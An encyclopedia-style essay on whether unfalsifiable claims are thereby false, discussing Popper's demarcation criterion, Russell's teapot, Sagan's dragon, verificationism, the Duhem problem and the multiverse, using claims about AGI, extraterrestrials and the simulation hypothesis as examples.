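# Does unfalsifiability imply falsity? Testability, truth, and claims about AGI, aliens and the simulation hypothesis

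## What the inference says and what "unfalsifiable" means

In the philosophy of science, a claim is falsifiable if some possible observation would contradict it, and unfalsifiable otherwise. The philosopher Karl Popper (1902–1994) made the distinction famous by using it to separate science from non-science. Outside philosophy, scientists and commentators use "unfalsifiable" more loosely as a general criticism, and some treat it as a reason to think a claim is wrong.

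The inference is that a claim is false because nothing could refute it. For example, someone might argue that nobody will build artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks) because no observation could refute the claim that someone eventually will. By the same reasoning, extraterrestrials do not exist because no search could show that they don't, and our world is not a computer simulation because no experiment could show that it isn't.

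Each of these arguments depends on the unstated premise that every unfalsifiable claim is false. *A Survey of Some Fundamental Problems*, the opening chapter of Popper's main book, compares the statement that it will rain here tomorrow, which a dry day would refute, with the statement that it will rain or not rain here tomorrow, which no weather could refute. The second statement is useless as a forecast but certain to be true, so the premise is false. One can revise the premise to exempt statements that are true by logic alone. The revised premise is harder to refute, and it is the version that matters for claims about AGI, aliens and simulations.

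### Three conclusions from one word

Most people who call a claim unfalsifiable do not say that it is false. They may mean that it is not science or that it deserves no attention. Whether a claim is false depends on what the world is like. Whether it is science depends on how one separates science from non-science, which philosophers call demarcation. Whether it deserves attention depends on how much it would matter if it were true and on what else one could do with the time.

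The simulation hypothesis, the claim that our world is a computer simulation, has drawn all these reactions except an outright verdict of "false". In Nautilus' *Mind the Gap Between Science and Religion*, the physicist Sabine Hossenfelder calls it unscientific because nobody inside the supposed simulation could test it. She adds that it does not conflict with science and that people may believe it if they like, though she thinks little of those who do. In *Your yearly dose of is-the-universe-a-simulation*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson objects that the hypothesis explains nothing, which bears more on whether it deserves attention than on whether it is true. He also recommends blaming it for being unfalsifiable "rather than for being falsified".

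It is hard to find anyone who explicitly argues that a claim is false because it is unfalsifiable. In the philosophy forum post *Unfalsifiability, valuation and "warranting belief"*, Hallucinogen (2026) collected the wordings they kept encountering. In all of them, the objection is that there is no reason to believe an unfalsifiable claim, or no way to know whether it is true, not that the claim is false. A forum post is weak evidence of what people think, but popular guides to reasoning also separate "untestable" from "false". Logically Fallacious' *Unfalsifiability*, an entry in an online list of fallacies, treats it as an error to assert confidently either that an untestable claim is true or that it is false.

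People still make the inference because they usually leave it unstated. Someone shows that a claim is untestable, the conversation moves on, and everyone then reasons as if the claim were false. Understanding how this happens requires Popper's criterion, which he and many others have illustrated with swans.

### Popper's criterion and the swans

Seeing ten thousand white swans doesn't prove that all swans are white, since the next one may be black, but seeing a single black swan refutes it. That black swan also proves a second claim, that a non-white swan exists. Seeing ten thousand white swans wouldn't refute this second claim, because there may be a black one on some other lake.

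"All swans are white" is a universal claim. "A non-white swan exists" is an existential claim, meaning a claim that something exists or happens somewhere, at some time, with no limit on place or date. An existential claim is verifiable (some possible observation would establish it as true) but unfalsifiable, while a universal claim is falsifiable but not verifiable. Popper (1959), in *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, traces this difference to the absence of a limit on place or date. Nobody can search all of space and time, so nobody can establish that a thing has never existed and never will, or that a universal law has no exception anywhere. Popper calls both kinds of claim "unilaterally decidable" because observation can settle them in only one direction.

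Denying an existential claim means asserting a universal one. For example, to deny that someone will build AGI at some time is to claim that there will be no AGI at any future time. That denial is falsifiable, which may make it look more scientific, but this doesn't make it true. "All swans are white" was also falsifiable, and it turned out to be false when black swans were found.

Popper based his account of science on universal claims because he thought that natural laws have this form. The conservation of energy, for example, can be stated as "there is no perpetual motion machine". He therefore proposed that a theory should count as empirical science only if experience could refute it. He disagreed with the philosophers of the Vienna Circle, whose standard was verification, which no natural law can meet. Popper's criterion also excludes isolated existential claims from science. He called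 these claims "metaphysical", by which he meant non-empirical rather than nonsensical.

He openly acknowledges that the asymmetry comes from the line he has chosen to draw, which he presents as a proposal for a convention. Universal and existential claims are logically symmetrical, but his line favours the universal ones. Whether or not people adopt the convention has no bearing on what colour swans are.

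The word "isolated" matters too, because an existential claim that belongs to a larger theory can tell people what to look for and may make the whole theory easier to refute. Popper considers the objection that physics itself contains existential claims, such as the claim that there is an element with atomic number 72. He answers that this claim was no help on its own. Every attempt to find the element failed until Niels Bohr deduced several of its properties from his theory. Researchers then discovered the element, which was named hafnium. Claims about AGI or extraterrestrials also rarely come entirely alone, so whether they can be tested depends largely on the other claims made with them.

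In *Science: Conjectures and Refutations*, a 1953 lecture first published in 1957 under another title, Popper also recalls that he wanted to distinguish science from pseudo-science. The problem that had troubled him since 1919 was "neither, 'When is a theory true?' nor, 'When is a theory acceptable?'" He knew that science often errs and that pseudo-science "may happen to stumble on the truth". His standard examples of irrefutable theories were the psychologies of Sigmund Freud and Alfred Adler, but he wrote that he did not doubt that much in them was of considerable importance.

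The mathematician Olle Häggström (2017) describes how some people get from the swan example to the unstated step. He calls them "vulgopopperians". They know a little Popper and like the asymmetry between the two swan claims. Given any two competing hypotheses, they find some asymmetry that puts nearly the whole burden of proof (the duty to give reasons, without which the other side's view stands) on the hypothesis they dislike. They then take the one they prefer to be correct until supporters of the other prove it conclusively.

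Häggström's example is a seminar that two colleagues in Gothenburg, Shalom Lappin and Devdatt Dubhashi, gave in May 2016. By his account, all three agreed that superintelligence, AI that far exceeds people across most intellectual tasks, is possible in principle, but they disagreed about whether human technology could produce it by 2100. He reports that the speakers treated "not by 2100" like "all swans are white", and held that it stands until someone refutes it by building the machine. They set aside evidence on the other side as showing "mere logical possibility". So they took the claim that superintelligence could arrive by 2100 to be false by default, without having to state that unfalsifiable claims are false.

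This is one party's account of an argument, and Dubhashi's side deserves a hearing. In a later exchange that Häggström quotes, a critic asks him "where is your evidence?" That is a fair question for any forecaster, but a lack of evidence would be just as much a problem for a perfectly falsifiable claim. The swan comparison also fits badly here, because the seminar's hypotheses were about what people can do by 2100 and so were not existential claims without limits.

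### Four ways to escape refutation

People use "unfalsifiable" for at least four different conditions, only some of which meet the strict definition. Symmetry's *Falsifiability and physics* contrasts theories vague or flexible enough to absorb any evidence with theories, such as string theory, about things too small for any foreseeable experiment. In *Falsifiability and shrug-ability*, the economist Noah Smith (2014) distinguishes three kinds. He thinks theories so vague that they explain anything deserve ridicule, and that scientists can forget theories nobody could test even in principle. He puts theories that present technology cannot test in a category between true and false, which he calls "shrug", until someone finds a use or a test for them. Popper's existential claims are a separate category.

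An existential claim can't be refuted if it specifies no time or place, as in "Somewhere, at some time, there is another person with exactly my face." Meeting the double would prove the claim, but no number of people with different faces would refute it. If the claim were that the double lives in Ghent today, a thorough search of the city could show it to be false.

Other claims have a test that nobody can yet carry out. Suppose a family has lost the combination to a locked safe and believes that grandfather's watch is inside. Finding the safe empty would refute their belief, so it is falsifiable in the strict sense but untestable at present. Such claims can become testable later. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* recounts Popper's own example, Copernicus's theory that the Earth goes round the Sun. At first the theory yielded no prediction that could have refuted it,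 but later astronomers found ways to test it.

A harder case is a claim that is observationally equivalent to its rival, meaning that the two predict exactly the same observations. Imagine that someone replaced your coffee cup last night with a perfect duplicate, identical down to the last molecule, and left no other trace. Some observations, such as a missing cup, would contradict both this story and the story that it is the same cup. But no observation would count against one without counting equally against the other, so observation alone cannot refute either in favour of its rival. Better instruments, which might help with the safe, will not help here. People should still prefer the story that it is the same cup, but they need a reason other than observation to do so.

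Finally, the people who hold a claim may keep it vague or revise it after each failure. A fortune-teller predicts a big change, and after an uneventful month she explains that the change was an inward one. Popper thought that astrologers worked this way, and he made related complaints about psychoanalysis and Marxism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* distinguishes the two. He thought psychoanalysis was compatible with every possible observation from the start, because its adherents could explain a man who drowns a child as easily as a man who dies trying to save one. Marxism, in his view, had begun with real predictions, but when they failed, its followers reinterpreted both the theory and the evidence to make them agree.

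Revising a theory after a failure can expose it to a new test instead of evading refutation. When astronomers in the nineteenth century found Uranus straying from the path that Newton's mechanics predicted, they kept Newton's mechanics and supposed that an unknown planet was pulling on Uranus. They calculated where that planet had to be, and in 1846 observers found Neptune. The fortune-teller's explanation, by contrast, doesn't expose her to any new test. Popper's remedy for such evasions was to agree beforehand on which observations would count as a refutation. The fault in these cases lies with the people who defend the claim, and the same claim might be quite testable if someone more careful defended it.

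### What critics charge against the three claims

Critics of claims about AGI often have several of these faults in mind at once. "Someone will build AGI", with no date, is an existential claim. Adding a date makes it falsifiable, provided that people agree on what would count as AGI, but nobody can test it until that date arrives. Critics make the charge of moving the target mostly in disputes about a different claim, that superintelligence would destroy humanity. *The unfalsifiable belief in doomsday superintelligence*, a question on the forum LessWrong, contains the complaint that whenever a critic rules out one way disaster could happen, another appears. Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, replied that every sentence of the complaint was false. He pointed to a report by Joseph Carlsmith that lays out the case as a series of premises leading to a conclusion, so that a reader who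 doubts the conclusion can say which premise fails. More recently, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, criticized Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their opening objection is that the book lacks evidence for what its title asserts, which is a different defect from being impossible to refute.

The charge against claims about extraterrestrials is almost entirely the existential one. *SETI Science* (2008), a blog post defending the search for extraterrestrial intelligence (SETI), reports the critics' argument that no amount of failed searching would be enough, because one could always look further. Another defender, in Counterbalance's *Doing the Experiment*, happily concedes the point, writing that in the debate over whether anyone is out there, "my position alone can be proven right". In a 2003 lecture, the novelist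 Michael Crichton also made the charge of vagueness, against the Drake equation, which multiplies estimated factors to give the number of civilisations that might be sending signals. He argued that because several of the factors are guesses, the answer can be anything from zero to billions, nobody can test it, and SETI is therefore not science. Even if he was right about the equation, his argument would not settle whether extraterrestrials exist.

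One objection to the simulation hypothesis is observational equivalence, meaning that a simulated world could look to its inhabitants just like an unsimulated one. Nick Bostrom (2025) explains why in *The Simulation Argument FAQ*. Beings able to simulate conscious people could presumably prevent anomalies, or edit the memory of anyone who noticed one. But Bostrom also points out that they could reveal themselves, for instance by making a window pop up in front of someone with a message that he or she is living in a simulation. A genuine message would settle the matter, but the lack of one so far does not, so the simulation hypothesis is in much the same position as the claim that a non-white swan exists.

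## The view that untestable claims should be treated as false

Hardly anyone says outright that unfalsifiable claims are false, but several philosophers and scientists have defended something close to it. Their reasoning has two steps. First, if nobody can test the claim that a thing exists, nobody can have evidence for it. Second, without any evidence that a thing exists, people should believe that it doesn't, instead of leaving the question open. Most of the writing on the second step comes from the philosophy of religion, because that step divides atheists, who deny that God exists, from agnostics, who neither affirm nor deny it. The same reasoning would apply equally to aliens or to the builders of a simulated world.

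### The teapot and the dragon

The best-known illustration comes from Bertrand Russell's *Is There a God?* (1952), an article that a London magazine commissioned but never printed. Russell complained that many religious people expect sceptics to disprove their doctrines. He imagined claiming that a china teapot, too small for any telescope to show, was orbiting the Sun between the Earth and Mars. Nobody could disprove this, he wrote, but if he went on to say that nobody was therefore entitled to doubt it, people would rightly think he was talking nonsense.

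Russell was defending doubt here, which is weaker than denial. Elsewhere in the article he declined to assert that the universe has no purpose, and said only that there was no evidence of one. He went further in a letter to a Mr Major, which Today in Science History dates to 1958, where he called himself an agnostic who was an atheist for all practical purposes. He wrote that nobody can prove the teapot isn't there, but nobody thinks it likely enough to matter in practice, and that he thought the Christian God just as unlikely. So the argument in the letter relies on the teapot being improbable as well as impossible to disprove.

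The astronomer Carl Sagan told a similar story in "The Dragon In My Garage", a chapter of his 1995 book *The Demon-Haunted World*. He opens the chapter by claiming to keep a fire-breathing dragon in his garage. A visitor sees only a ladder, some paint cans and a tricycle, and learns that the dragon is invisible. The visitor suggests putting flour on the floor to catch its footprints, but the dragon floats. An infrared sensor won't detect the fire because it is heatless, and spray paint won't stick to the dragon because it has no body. Sagan then asks how such a dragon differs from no dragon, and what could have convinced its owner that it was there.

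His second question is the better argument. A dragon that affects nothing has not affected its owner either, so he would hold the same belief whether or not the dragon existed. The owner's word is no evidence, and a visitor with no other evidence has no reason to believe him. This supports the first step of the reasoning well, at least for things that leave no trace. It doesn't cover unfalsifiable claims that an observation could prove, such as the claim that a non-white swan exists.

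Sagan calls untestable claims "veridically worthless", but his advice is milder than declaring them false. He first suggests putting the dragon on hold, with the Scottish courts' verdict of "not proved". Later he imagines many people reporting dragons whose footprints appear only when no sceptic is looking, and recommends tentatively rejecting the dragons while staying open to new data. He also says that present evidence is strongly against the dragon, so he evidently thinks that evidence bears on the claim.

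### From doubt to disbelief

In the 1960s the philosophers Norwood Russell Hanson and Michael Scriven argued that people should disbelieve in God rather than remain agnostic. Hanson accused agnostics of applying two standards. They ask believers for ordinary evidence that God exists and find it lacking, but they ask atheists for conclusive proof that God does not exist, which nobody demands before denying that there are mermaids. Hanson held that, by the ordinary standard, having no good reason to think that something exists is itself a good reason to think that it doesn't.

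Hanson thought that God's existence was testable. He said he would be convinced if, after a thunderclap one morning, a gigantic figure appeared in the sky and announced to everyone that he existed. Hanson based his case for disbelief on the lack of reasons to believe, and he would have argued the same way about a testable claim.

Scriven's example was Santa Claus. As Queensborough Community College's *Philosophy of Religion* summarises it, children find Santa plausible, but as they grow up they realise that there isn't the least evidence for him. They then conclude that he isn't real, without trying to prove it or waiting for someone else to do so. Scriven thought this was the right response.

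There are good reasons to treat untestable claims as false. Someone who suspends judgment about Russell's orbiting teapot because nobody can rule it out should also suspend judgment about an orbiting milk jug, an orbiting sugar bowl and any similar object. Nobody does this, and it would be odd to call someone dogmatic for denying that these objects are in orbit.

People reason this way about many other things. Eva and Hartmann give the examples of someone who believes a defendant is innocent because nobody can prove her guilty, and someone who leaves a fan on overnight because there is no good reason to think it dangerous. They add that it is hard to explain why such reasoning works. Standard Bayesian epistemology, which treats beliefs as probabilities that people revise in response to evidence, has no agreed rule for revising them when there is no relevant evidence. One might also hesitate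 to reason this way because a court that acquits the defendant for lack of proof has decided how to treat her, but she may still be guilty.

### What physicists dropped with the ether

Another argument for disbelief comes from the history of physics. In the nineteenth century most physicists thought that light was a wave in the ether, a medium filling all of space. In 1887 Albert Michelson and Edward Morley tried to detect the Earth's motion through the ether by sending light back and forth along two paths of equal length at right angles to each other. According to the ether theory, the round trip along the direction of the Earth's motion should have taken longer than the trip across it, by a factor of 1/√(1 − v²/c²), where v is the Earth's speed through the ether and c is the speed of light. They found no difference of the size they expected.

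Hendrik Lorentz and George FitzGerald independently proposed that an object moving through the ether shrinks along its direction of motion by a factor of √(1 − v²/c²). At the Earth's orbital speed, the contraction is about five parts in a billion. The shorter path exactly cancels the delay, so the experiment shows no effect of the motion. Lorentz then developed a fuller theory, and Henri Poincaré corrected it. In this theory, moving clocks also run slow. The finished theory implied that no experiment could reveal motion through the ether.

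In 1905 Albert Einstein derived the same equations without the ether, in what became the special theory of relativity. He assumed that the laws of physics are the same for everyone in steady motion, and that the speed of light does not depend on the motion of its source. He called the ether "superfluous". The two theories predicted the same observations, but physicists chose Einstein's.

Physicists kept all of Lorentz's equations and predictions but dropped the ether, whose state of rest had no effect on any prediction. They also dropped the idea that only observers at rest in the ether measure true lengths and times. Lorentz had to suppose that all the forces holding matter together respond to motion through the ether in just the way that makes it undetectable, whereas in Einstein's theory this follows from a general principle. Einstein's approach also led him to a new theory of gravity,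 which made predictions that astronomers could check.

Physicists do discard undetectable things, and this has served them well. But leaving a thing out of a theory is different from saying that it doesn't exist. A map of the London Underground leaves out the sewers, but that is no evidence that London has none. Einstein drew this distinction in a 1920 lecture at Leiden, where he said that special relativity does not compel anyone to deny the ether, only to stop attributing a state of motion to it. Lorentz continued to prefer an ether at rest, and his predictions were just as accurate.

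Many physicists go further and say that Lorentz's ether doesn't exist, and they may well be right. Their best reason is that it would be a remarkable coincidence if every force in nature acted in just the way needed to hide it. That is a reason to think the ether improbable, but it would count just as much against a testable theory that needed the same coincidence. Physicists can leave the builders of a simulation out of their equations, as Einstein left out the ether in 1905, but they too would need a further reason to deny that the builders exist.

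### Why the teapot seems false

Almost everyone is confident that Russell's teapot isn't there. If this were because the claim is untestable, they should be just as confident that equally undetectable objects don't exist. Suppose Russell had said that a teapot-sized stone was orbiting the Sun between the Earth and Mars. No telescope can currently find the stone either, yet an astronomer would accept the claim without hesitation, because the inner solar system contains a lot of loose rock. People believe in the stone and reject the teapot because of what they know about stones and teapots.

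The philosopher Alvin Plantinga argued in a 2014 New York Times interview that there is evidence against a teapot orbiting the Sun. As far as anyone knows, he said, a teapot could get there only if a country with a space programme put it there. No such country is frivolous enough to do so, and if one had, it would have been in the news. Mark Sharlow makes a related criticism in a paper whose abstract appears in Secular Frontier's *The End of the Teapot Argument for Atheism*. He calls the argument circular. Because there is indirect evidence against teapots in space, he argues, anyone who compares God to the teapot has assumed that there is similar evidence against God, which the comparison was supposed to show.

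Peter van Inwagen, another philosopher critical of the teapot argument, makes the point in terms of prior probability, meaning the probability of a hypothesis before one considers a given piece of evidence. According to a reader's comment at exapologist (2012), a blog on the philosophy of religion, his criticism depends on the claim that the teapot's prior probability is "essentially zero" while God's is not. The reader replies that people rarely agree about prior probabilities, and another adds that hearing an idea often enough makes it seem more plausible than it is. These are fair replies in a dispute about God, but they don't support the argument that untestable claims are false, because both sides are now arguing about how probable God and the teapot are. A further reader objects that Russell never made the argument that van Inwagen attacks, which is true of the 1952 article but less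 clearly true of the 1958 letter.

Paul Draper, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Atheism and Agnosticism*, thinks that the teapot and Santa Claus are bad analogies that have sidetracked the debate. He prefers the "low priors argument". If a hypothesis starts with a very low probability and the evidence is ambiguous or absent, its probability stays very low, so people can reasonably believe it is false. He applies this to a God who is all-powerful, all-knowing and morally perfect. He suggests that, before any evidence is considered, mind is about as likely to have come before matter as matter before mind. But such a God is a very specific version of the idea that mind came first, and every added detail is another way for it to be wrong. Draper acknowledges that people dispute the argument's premises.

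The low priors argument is the best available case for disbelief without evidence, and it doesn't depend on testability. It can even favour the unfalsifiable claim. "Someone will build AGI at some time" is less specific than "someone will build AGI by 2040", so it is at least as probable, although only the dated claim is falsifiable.

In *Absence of evidence, evidence of absence and the atheist's teapot*, Brian Garvey (2010) finds a different fault in the analogy. He points out that people who disagree about the teapot can agree about everything else in the world, but an atheist and a believer cannot, because the atheist is committed to a different account of why the universe exists and is the way it is. A single inhabited planet in a remote galaxy resembles the teapot in this respect. The simulation hypothesis is more like the existence of God, since anyone who denies it must hold a different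 view of what our whole world is from someone who accepts it.

### What a lack of reasons can show

A separate question is whether any general rule lets us conclude that a claim is false because we have no reason to believe it. Draper starts with the broadest such rule, that a lack of grounds for a claim is always a good reason to think it false, and refutes it with the example of a coin toss. Before the toss, nobody has grounds for believing that the coin will land heads, but that is no reason to believe that it won't.

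A rule that treated every untestable claim as false would lead to a contradiction. No observation could count against either the claim that there is a wholly undetectable dragon in the garage or the claim that there isn't. The rule would make both claims false, but one of them must be true.

Defenders therefore restrict the rule to claims that something exists. As Graham Oppy states it in *Weak Agnosticism Defended* (1994), the restricted rule rationally requires people who have no positive evidence for a kind of thing to believe that there are no such things. People with no positive evidence for the dragon would then have to believe that it doesn't exist. Oppy notes that strong agnostics reject this rule, and Draper gives a reason why one might. Intelligent life in a distant galaxy could easily exist without anyone on Earth having evidence of it, so the lack of evidence gives us little reason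 to believe that it doesn't exist.

Draper then considers a narrower rule, which applies only where people would expect to have evidence if the thing existed. Kraay (2007) endorses a similar condition in *Absence of Evidence and Evidence of Absence*. A glance into the kitchen is enough to rule out an elephant but hardly counts against a spider. The narrower rule is much more plausible, but it doesn't help against untestable claims, because it works best for things that would be easy to detect and not at all for things that would leave no trace. Each time Sagan's dragon owner explains away a test, he removes a reason to believe in the dragon, but he also makes the failed test weaker evidence against it.

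Another defence is that disbelief needs no evidence because it is only the lack of a belief. Michael Antony rejects this in Philosophy Now's *Where's The Evidence*, along with four other arguments that atheists need not give evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry explains why philosophers usually distinguish disbelief from lack of belief. If lacking belief in God were enough to make someone an atheist, babies, cats and rocks would be atheists too. Similarly, a person who only lacks the belief that AGI will arrive needs no argument, but has also made no forecast. Anyone who forecasts that it will never arrive needs reasons, regardless of who has the burden of proof.

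Scriven's and Hanson's argument also requires that there be no reasons of any kind for the claim, which is much harder to show than that the claim can't be tested. Scriven himself, as quoted in the course notes for the University of Colorado's *Philosophy 1600*, said that any method of showing a belief to be likely is a justification of it. For example, nobody can check whether the scrolls lost from the ancient library of Alexandria contained a spelling mistake, but at least one almost certainly did, because scribes made mistakes in the manuscripts that survive and the library held a great many scrolls.

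Supporters of claims about AGI, extraterrestrials and the simulation hypothesis also offer indirect reasons. Human brains show that matter can produce general intelligence, and life on Earth shows that a planet can produce people who build radio telescopes. Nick Bostrom's argument for taking the simulation hypothesis seriously starts from what advanced civilisations might do with their computers, and it doesn't require anyone to detect a simulation from inside. Any of these reasons may be weak, but to apply Scriven's principle, a critic would have to show that they have no force at all. Showing that the claims are untestable isn't enough.

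## The view that untestable claims should be left out of inquiry

Many critics of untestable claims don't call them false. Some think such claims have no content and so are neither true nor false. Others think the claims might be true but that scientists shouldn't investigate them.

### Ayer's criterion of meaning

The boldest of these critics were the verificationists, most of them connected with the Vienna Circle of the 1920s and 1930s. A. J. Ayer introduced their ideas to English readers in *Language, Truth, and Logic* (1936). Leaving aside tautologies, he held that a sentence makes a factual claim, for a given person, only if that person knows which observations would lead them to accept or reject it. He thought any other sentence might stir people's feelings but could not inform them about the world.

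Ayer thought a claim could be meaningful even if no one was able to make the observations that would test it. When he was writing, no rocket could reach the far side of the Moon, but he knew what a visitor would see if there were mountains there, so he counted the claim that there were as meaningful. He didn't ask for proof either, only that experience could make a claim probable. His example of a sentence that failed this test was the philosopher F. H. Bradley's statement that the Absolute, his name for reality as a whole, "enters into, but is itself incapable of, evolution and progress". Ayer couldn't conceive of an observation that would help anyone decide whether this was true.

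Ayer thought that "God exists" failed in the same way, if God is a being beyond the observable world, and that the sentence was therefore neither true nor false. He pointed out that the atheist's claim that God does not exist would then be nonsense too, because only a meaningful statement can have a meaningful denial. He thought agnostics were also wrong, because they suppose that there is a real question to which nobody knows the answer.

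So verificationism contradicts the inference from "unfalsifiable" to "false". A critic who calls the simulation hypothesis meaningless can't also say that we don't live in a simulation. Most of the claims that people now dismiss as unfalsifiable would be meaningful under Ayer's criterion. We can describe what it would be like to meet an extraterrestrial or use an AGI, and the builders of a simulation could announce themselves. Only a simulation hypothesis that ruled out all possible evidence of the simulation would be meaningless.

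### Why the criterion failed

Verificationists never found a version of their criterion that excluded metaphysics but kept science. Carl Hempel, who sympathised with their aims, reviewed the attempts in *Problems and changes in the empiricist criterion of meaning* (1950).

Under the strictest version, a sentence has meaning only if observations could conclusively prove it. Scientific laws would then be meaningless, since nobody can observe every case, and Ayer rejected this version for that reason. It would also make "There is a unicorn" meaningful but its denial, "There are no unicorns", meaningless. Hempel thought this unacceptable, because if a sentence can be true or false, so can its denial.

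Requiring meaningful sentences to be conclusively refutable instead of provable reverses the problem by making "There is a unicorn" meaningless. This requirement also lets in sentences that verificationists wanted to keep out. Seeing a black swan would refute "All swans are white and the Absolute is perfect", so the whole sentence would count as meaningful.

Even a rule that allowed any sentence that observations could either prove or refute would exclude "Every substance has a solvent". Observations can't prove it, because nobody can check every substance, and they can't refute it, because nobody can show that a particular substance has no solvent. *Verificationism* (2011), a set of course notes from the University of Notre Dame, adds that the rule would exclude claims about electrons too. Nobody observes electrons directly, and their existence doesn't follow from the observations they explain.

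Ayer's version was looser. He counted a sentence as meaningful if someone could add it to some other premises and deduce an observation that didn't follow from those premises alone. By this test, scientific laws and claims about electrons are meaningful, but Isaiah Berlin pointed out that every other sentence is too. For example, one can add "The Absolute is lazy" to the premise "If the Absolute is lazy, this apple is red" and deduce that the apple is red.

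In 1946 Ayer tried to prevent this by requiring the extra premises to be testable themselves or true by definition. The logician Alonzo Church then found a way round the restriction that works for any sentence *s*. Take three observation sentences *p*, *q* and *r*, none of which implies another, and combine them with *s* as follows:

(not-*p* and *q*) or (*r* and not-*s*)

This combination and *p* together imply *r*, so the combination is testable and Ayer has to allow it as a premise. The combination and *s* together imply *q*, so *s* counts as meaningful unless *q* already follows from the combination alone. In that case, *r* and not-*s* together imply *q*, so not-*s* counts as meaningful. Either "The Absolute is lazy" or its denial therefore passes the test.

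Hempel concluded that it was useless to go on looking for a criterion of this kind, because every version would be too strict, too lax or both. He suggested asking instead whether a sentence translates into a language built from words for observable things, but he doubted that this would work for scientific terms such as "electric field".

Critics also asked whether the criterion passes its own test, since it isn't true by definition and no observation seems to bear on it. This objection is popular with defenders of religion, and Catholic Answers' *Is the Belief God Exists Meaningless* makes it by asking how much the criterion weighs. One reply is that the criterion is a proposal about how to use language, so it doesn't need to be true. Carnap, in *Testability and Meaning*, treated the choice between versions of the requirement as a practical decision. This removes the contradiction, but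 it also means that someone can reject the criterion without making a factual mistake, and that adopting it doesn't show the claims it excludes are meaningless.

### The gardener and the road

The philosopher Antony Flew made a narrower charge in "Theology and Falsification", a short paper from 1950. He adapted John Wisdom's story of two explorers who find flowers and weeds growing in a jungle clearing. One says that a gardener must look after it. They keep watch, put up an electric fence and patrol with bloodhounds, but find no one. The believer decides that the gardener is invisible, has no scent and can't feel electric shocks. The other explorer asks how such a gardener differs from an imaginary one, or from no gardener at all.

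Flew's story has much the same plot as Sagan's story of the dragon, but Flew drew a different conclusion. He argued that to assert something is to deny its opposite, so people who let nothing count against a statement are no longer asserting anything. He had in mind believers who say that God loves us as a father loves his children. When a child is dying of throat cancer and no help comes from God, they explain that God's love isn't like human love. Flew called repeated qualification of this kind "death by a thousand qualifications", because each one makes the statement rule out less, until it rules out nothing.

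Flew's argument works well against people who keep changing what they mean. But in the same discussion, Basil Mitchell replied that many believers let suffering count against God's love but refuse to treat it as decisive. The argument also doesn't show that every unfalsifiable claim is empty. "A non-white swan exists" is unfalsifiable, but it rules out a world in which every swan is white.

John Hick, a philosopher of religion, argued in 1960 that a claim can be open to confirmation even if it could never be refuted. He imagined two men travelling along a road, one believing that it leads to a Celestial City and the other that it leads nowhere. Nothing that happens on the way settles the argument. But if there is a city, they will both see it when they turn the last corner, so they do disagree about a fact. Hick was thinking of the belief in life after death. If people survive death, they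 will find out that they have, but if they don't, nobody will be there to discover that the belief was false.

Hick's other example was the claim that three sevens in a row occur somewhere in the decimal expansion of π. Calculating more digits could prove the claim but never refute it, because the sevens could still come later. They do occur, so the claim was clear and true even though it was unfalsifiable. "Someone will build AGI at some time" has the same form. Hick's reply shows that such claims have content, but it gives no reason to think they are true.

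Scientists have been comfortable with at least one unfalsifiable doctrine, determinism, which holds that strict laws fix everything that happens. Each newly discovered law seems to support it, but when an event looks random, a determinist can always say that nobody has found the law behind it yet. The philosopher John Watkins, who discussed determinism in *Between Analytic and Empirical*, called such views "haunted-universe doctrines", because the belief that a house is haunted can also be supported but not refuted.

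### What an experiment can settle

Few philosophers still defend verificationism, but some scientists follow a similar rule of conduct. In "Newton's Flaming Laser Sword" (2004), the Australian mathematician Mike Alder recommends not debating anything that experiment can't settle. He chose the name because he thought the rule was sharper and more dangerous than Occam's razor. On his view, arguing about untestable claims is a waste of time, whether or not they are true or meaningful. Alder admitted that the rule seems to exclude almost everything else along with the nonsense. It also seems to exclude debate about itself, since it is hard to think of an experiment that would settle whether it is a good rule.

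Another difficulty is that experiments rarely settle one claim at a time. The French physicist Pierre Duhem explained why in 1906, using Léon Foucault's 1850 experiment on the speed of light. Newton's theory that light consists of particles predicted that light would travel faster in water than in air. Foucault found that it travels more slowly, and many physicists took this to refute the claim that light consists of particles. Duhem objected that the prediction didn't follow from that claim alone. Physicists had also made assumptions about how water attracts the particles and how the particles respond. Foucault had shown that at least one of these assumptions or the claim itself was wrong, but not which, so a physicist could have kept the claim and changed the other assumptions.

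Suppose that a hypothesis H and some auxiliary assumptions A together imply an observation O. If O doesn't occur, then H or something in A is false, but we can't tell which by logic alone. Mano Singham makes the same point in Scientific American's *The Idea That a Scientific Theory Can Be ‘Falsified’ Is a Myth*. The biologist J. B. S. Haldane supposedly said that fossil rabbits from the Precambrian would make him give up the theory of evolution. But dating such a fossil would require physics, chemistry and geology, and the mistake might be in one of those instead.

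When an observation conflicts with a theory, physicists have no fixed rule for deciding where the mistake lies. They correctly attributed irregularities in the orbit of Uranus to an unseen planet, Neptune. They tried the same explanation for Mercury, whose orbit also disagreed with Newton's theory, but they never found the planet, which they had named Vulcan. Newton's theory was at fault, and Einstein's general relativity explained the orbit. In 2011, the OPERA experiment seemed to detect neutrinos travelling faster than light. Hardly any physicists gave up relativity, and the team later traced the result to faults in its equipment, including a badly connected cable.

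Because of the Duhem problem, nobody can sort claims into testable and untestable ones by examining each claim alone. A claim that predicts nothing by itself may predict something in combination with others. Testing is still possible, since people can check the other assumptions a test relies on, such as that a cable is properly connected.

### The dispute over the multiverse

This matters for the multiverse, the idea that regions far beyond the part of space we can observe have very different conditions, perhaps including different laws of physics. Light from those regions has not had time to reach us and may never do so. In *Defend the integrity of physics*, published in *Nature*, the cosmologists George Ellis and Joe Silk (2014) objected to both the multiverse and string theory, which says that matter ultimately consists of tiny strings. They argued that some physicists wanted to exempt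 elegant theories from testing. They proposed asking a theory's supporters what evidence would persuade them to abandon it, and wrote that the theory isn't scientific if there is none.

Neither Ellis and Silk nor Sabine Hossenfelder says that there is no multiverse. In her Nautilus article, Hossenfelder treats both the simulation hypothesis and the idea that copies of us live in parallel worlds as things people may believe but shouldn't call science.

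The physicist Sean Carroll thinks that this view leaves out too much. In *Beyond Falsifiability*, Carroll (2018) distinguishes theories that are compatible with anything from theories that are definite but difficult or impossible to test. He agrees that the first kind are useless, and even says that they have no chance of being true, which is close to Ayer's view. But he puts the multiverse in the second group. Someone who could look beyond our horizon would see whether conditions change there. If that counts as a possible observation, the multiverse is falsifiable in the strict sense, though nobody will ever test it this way.

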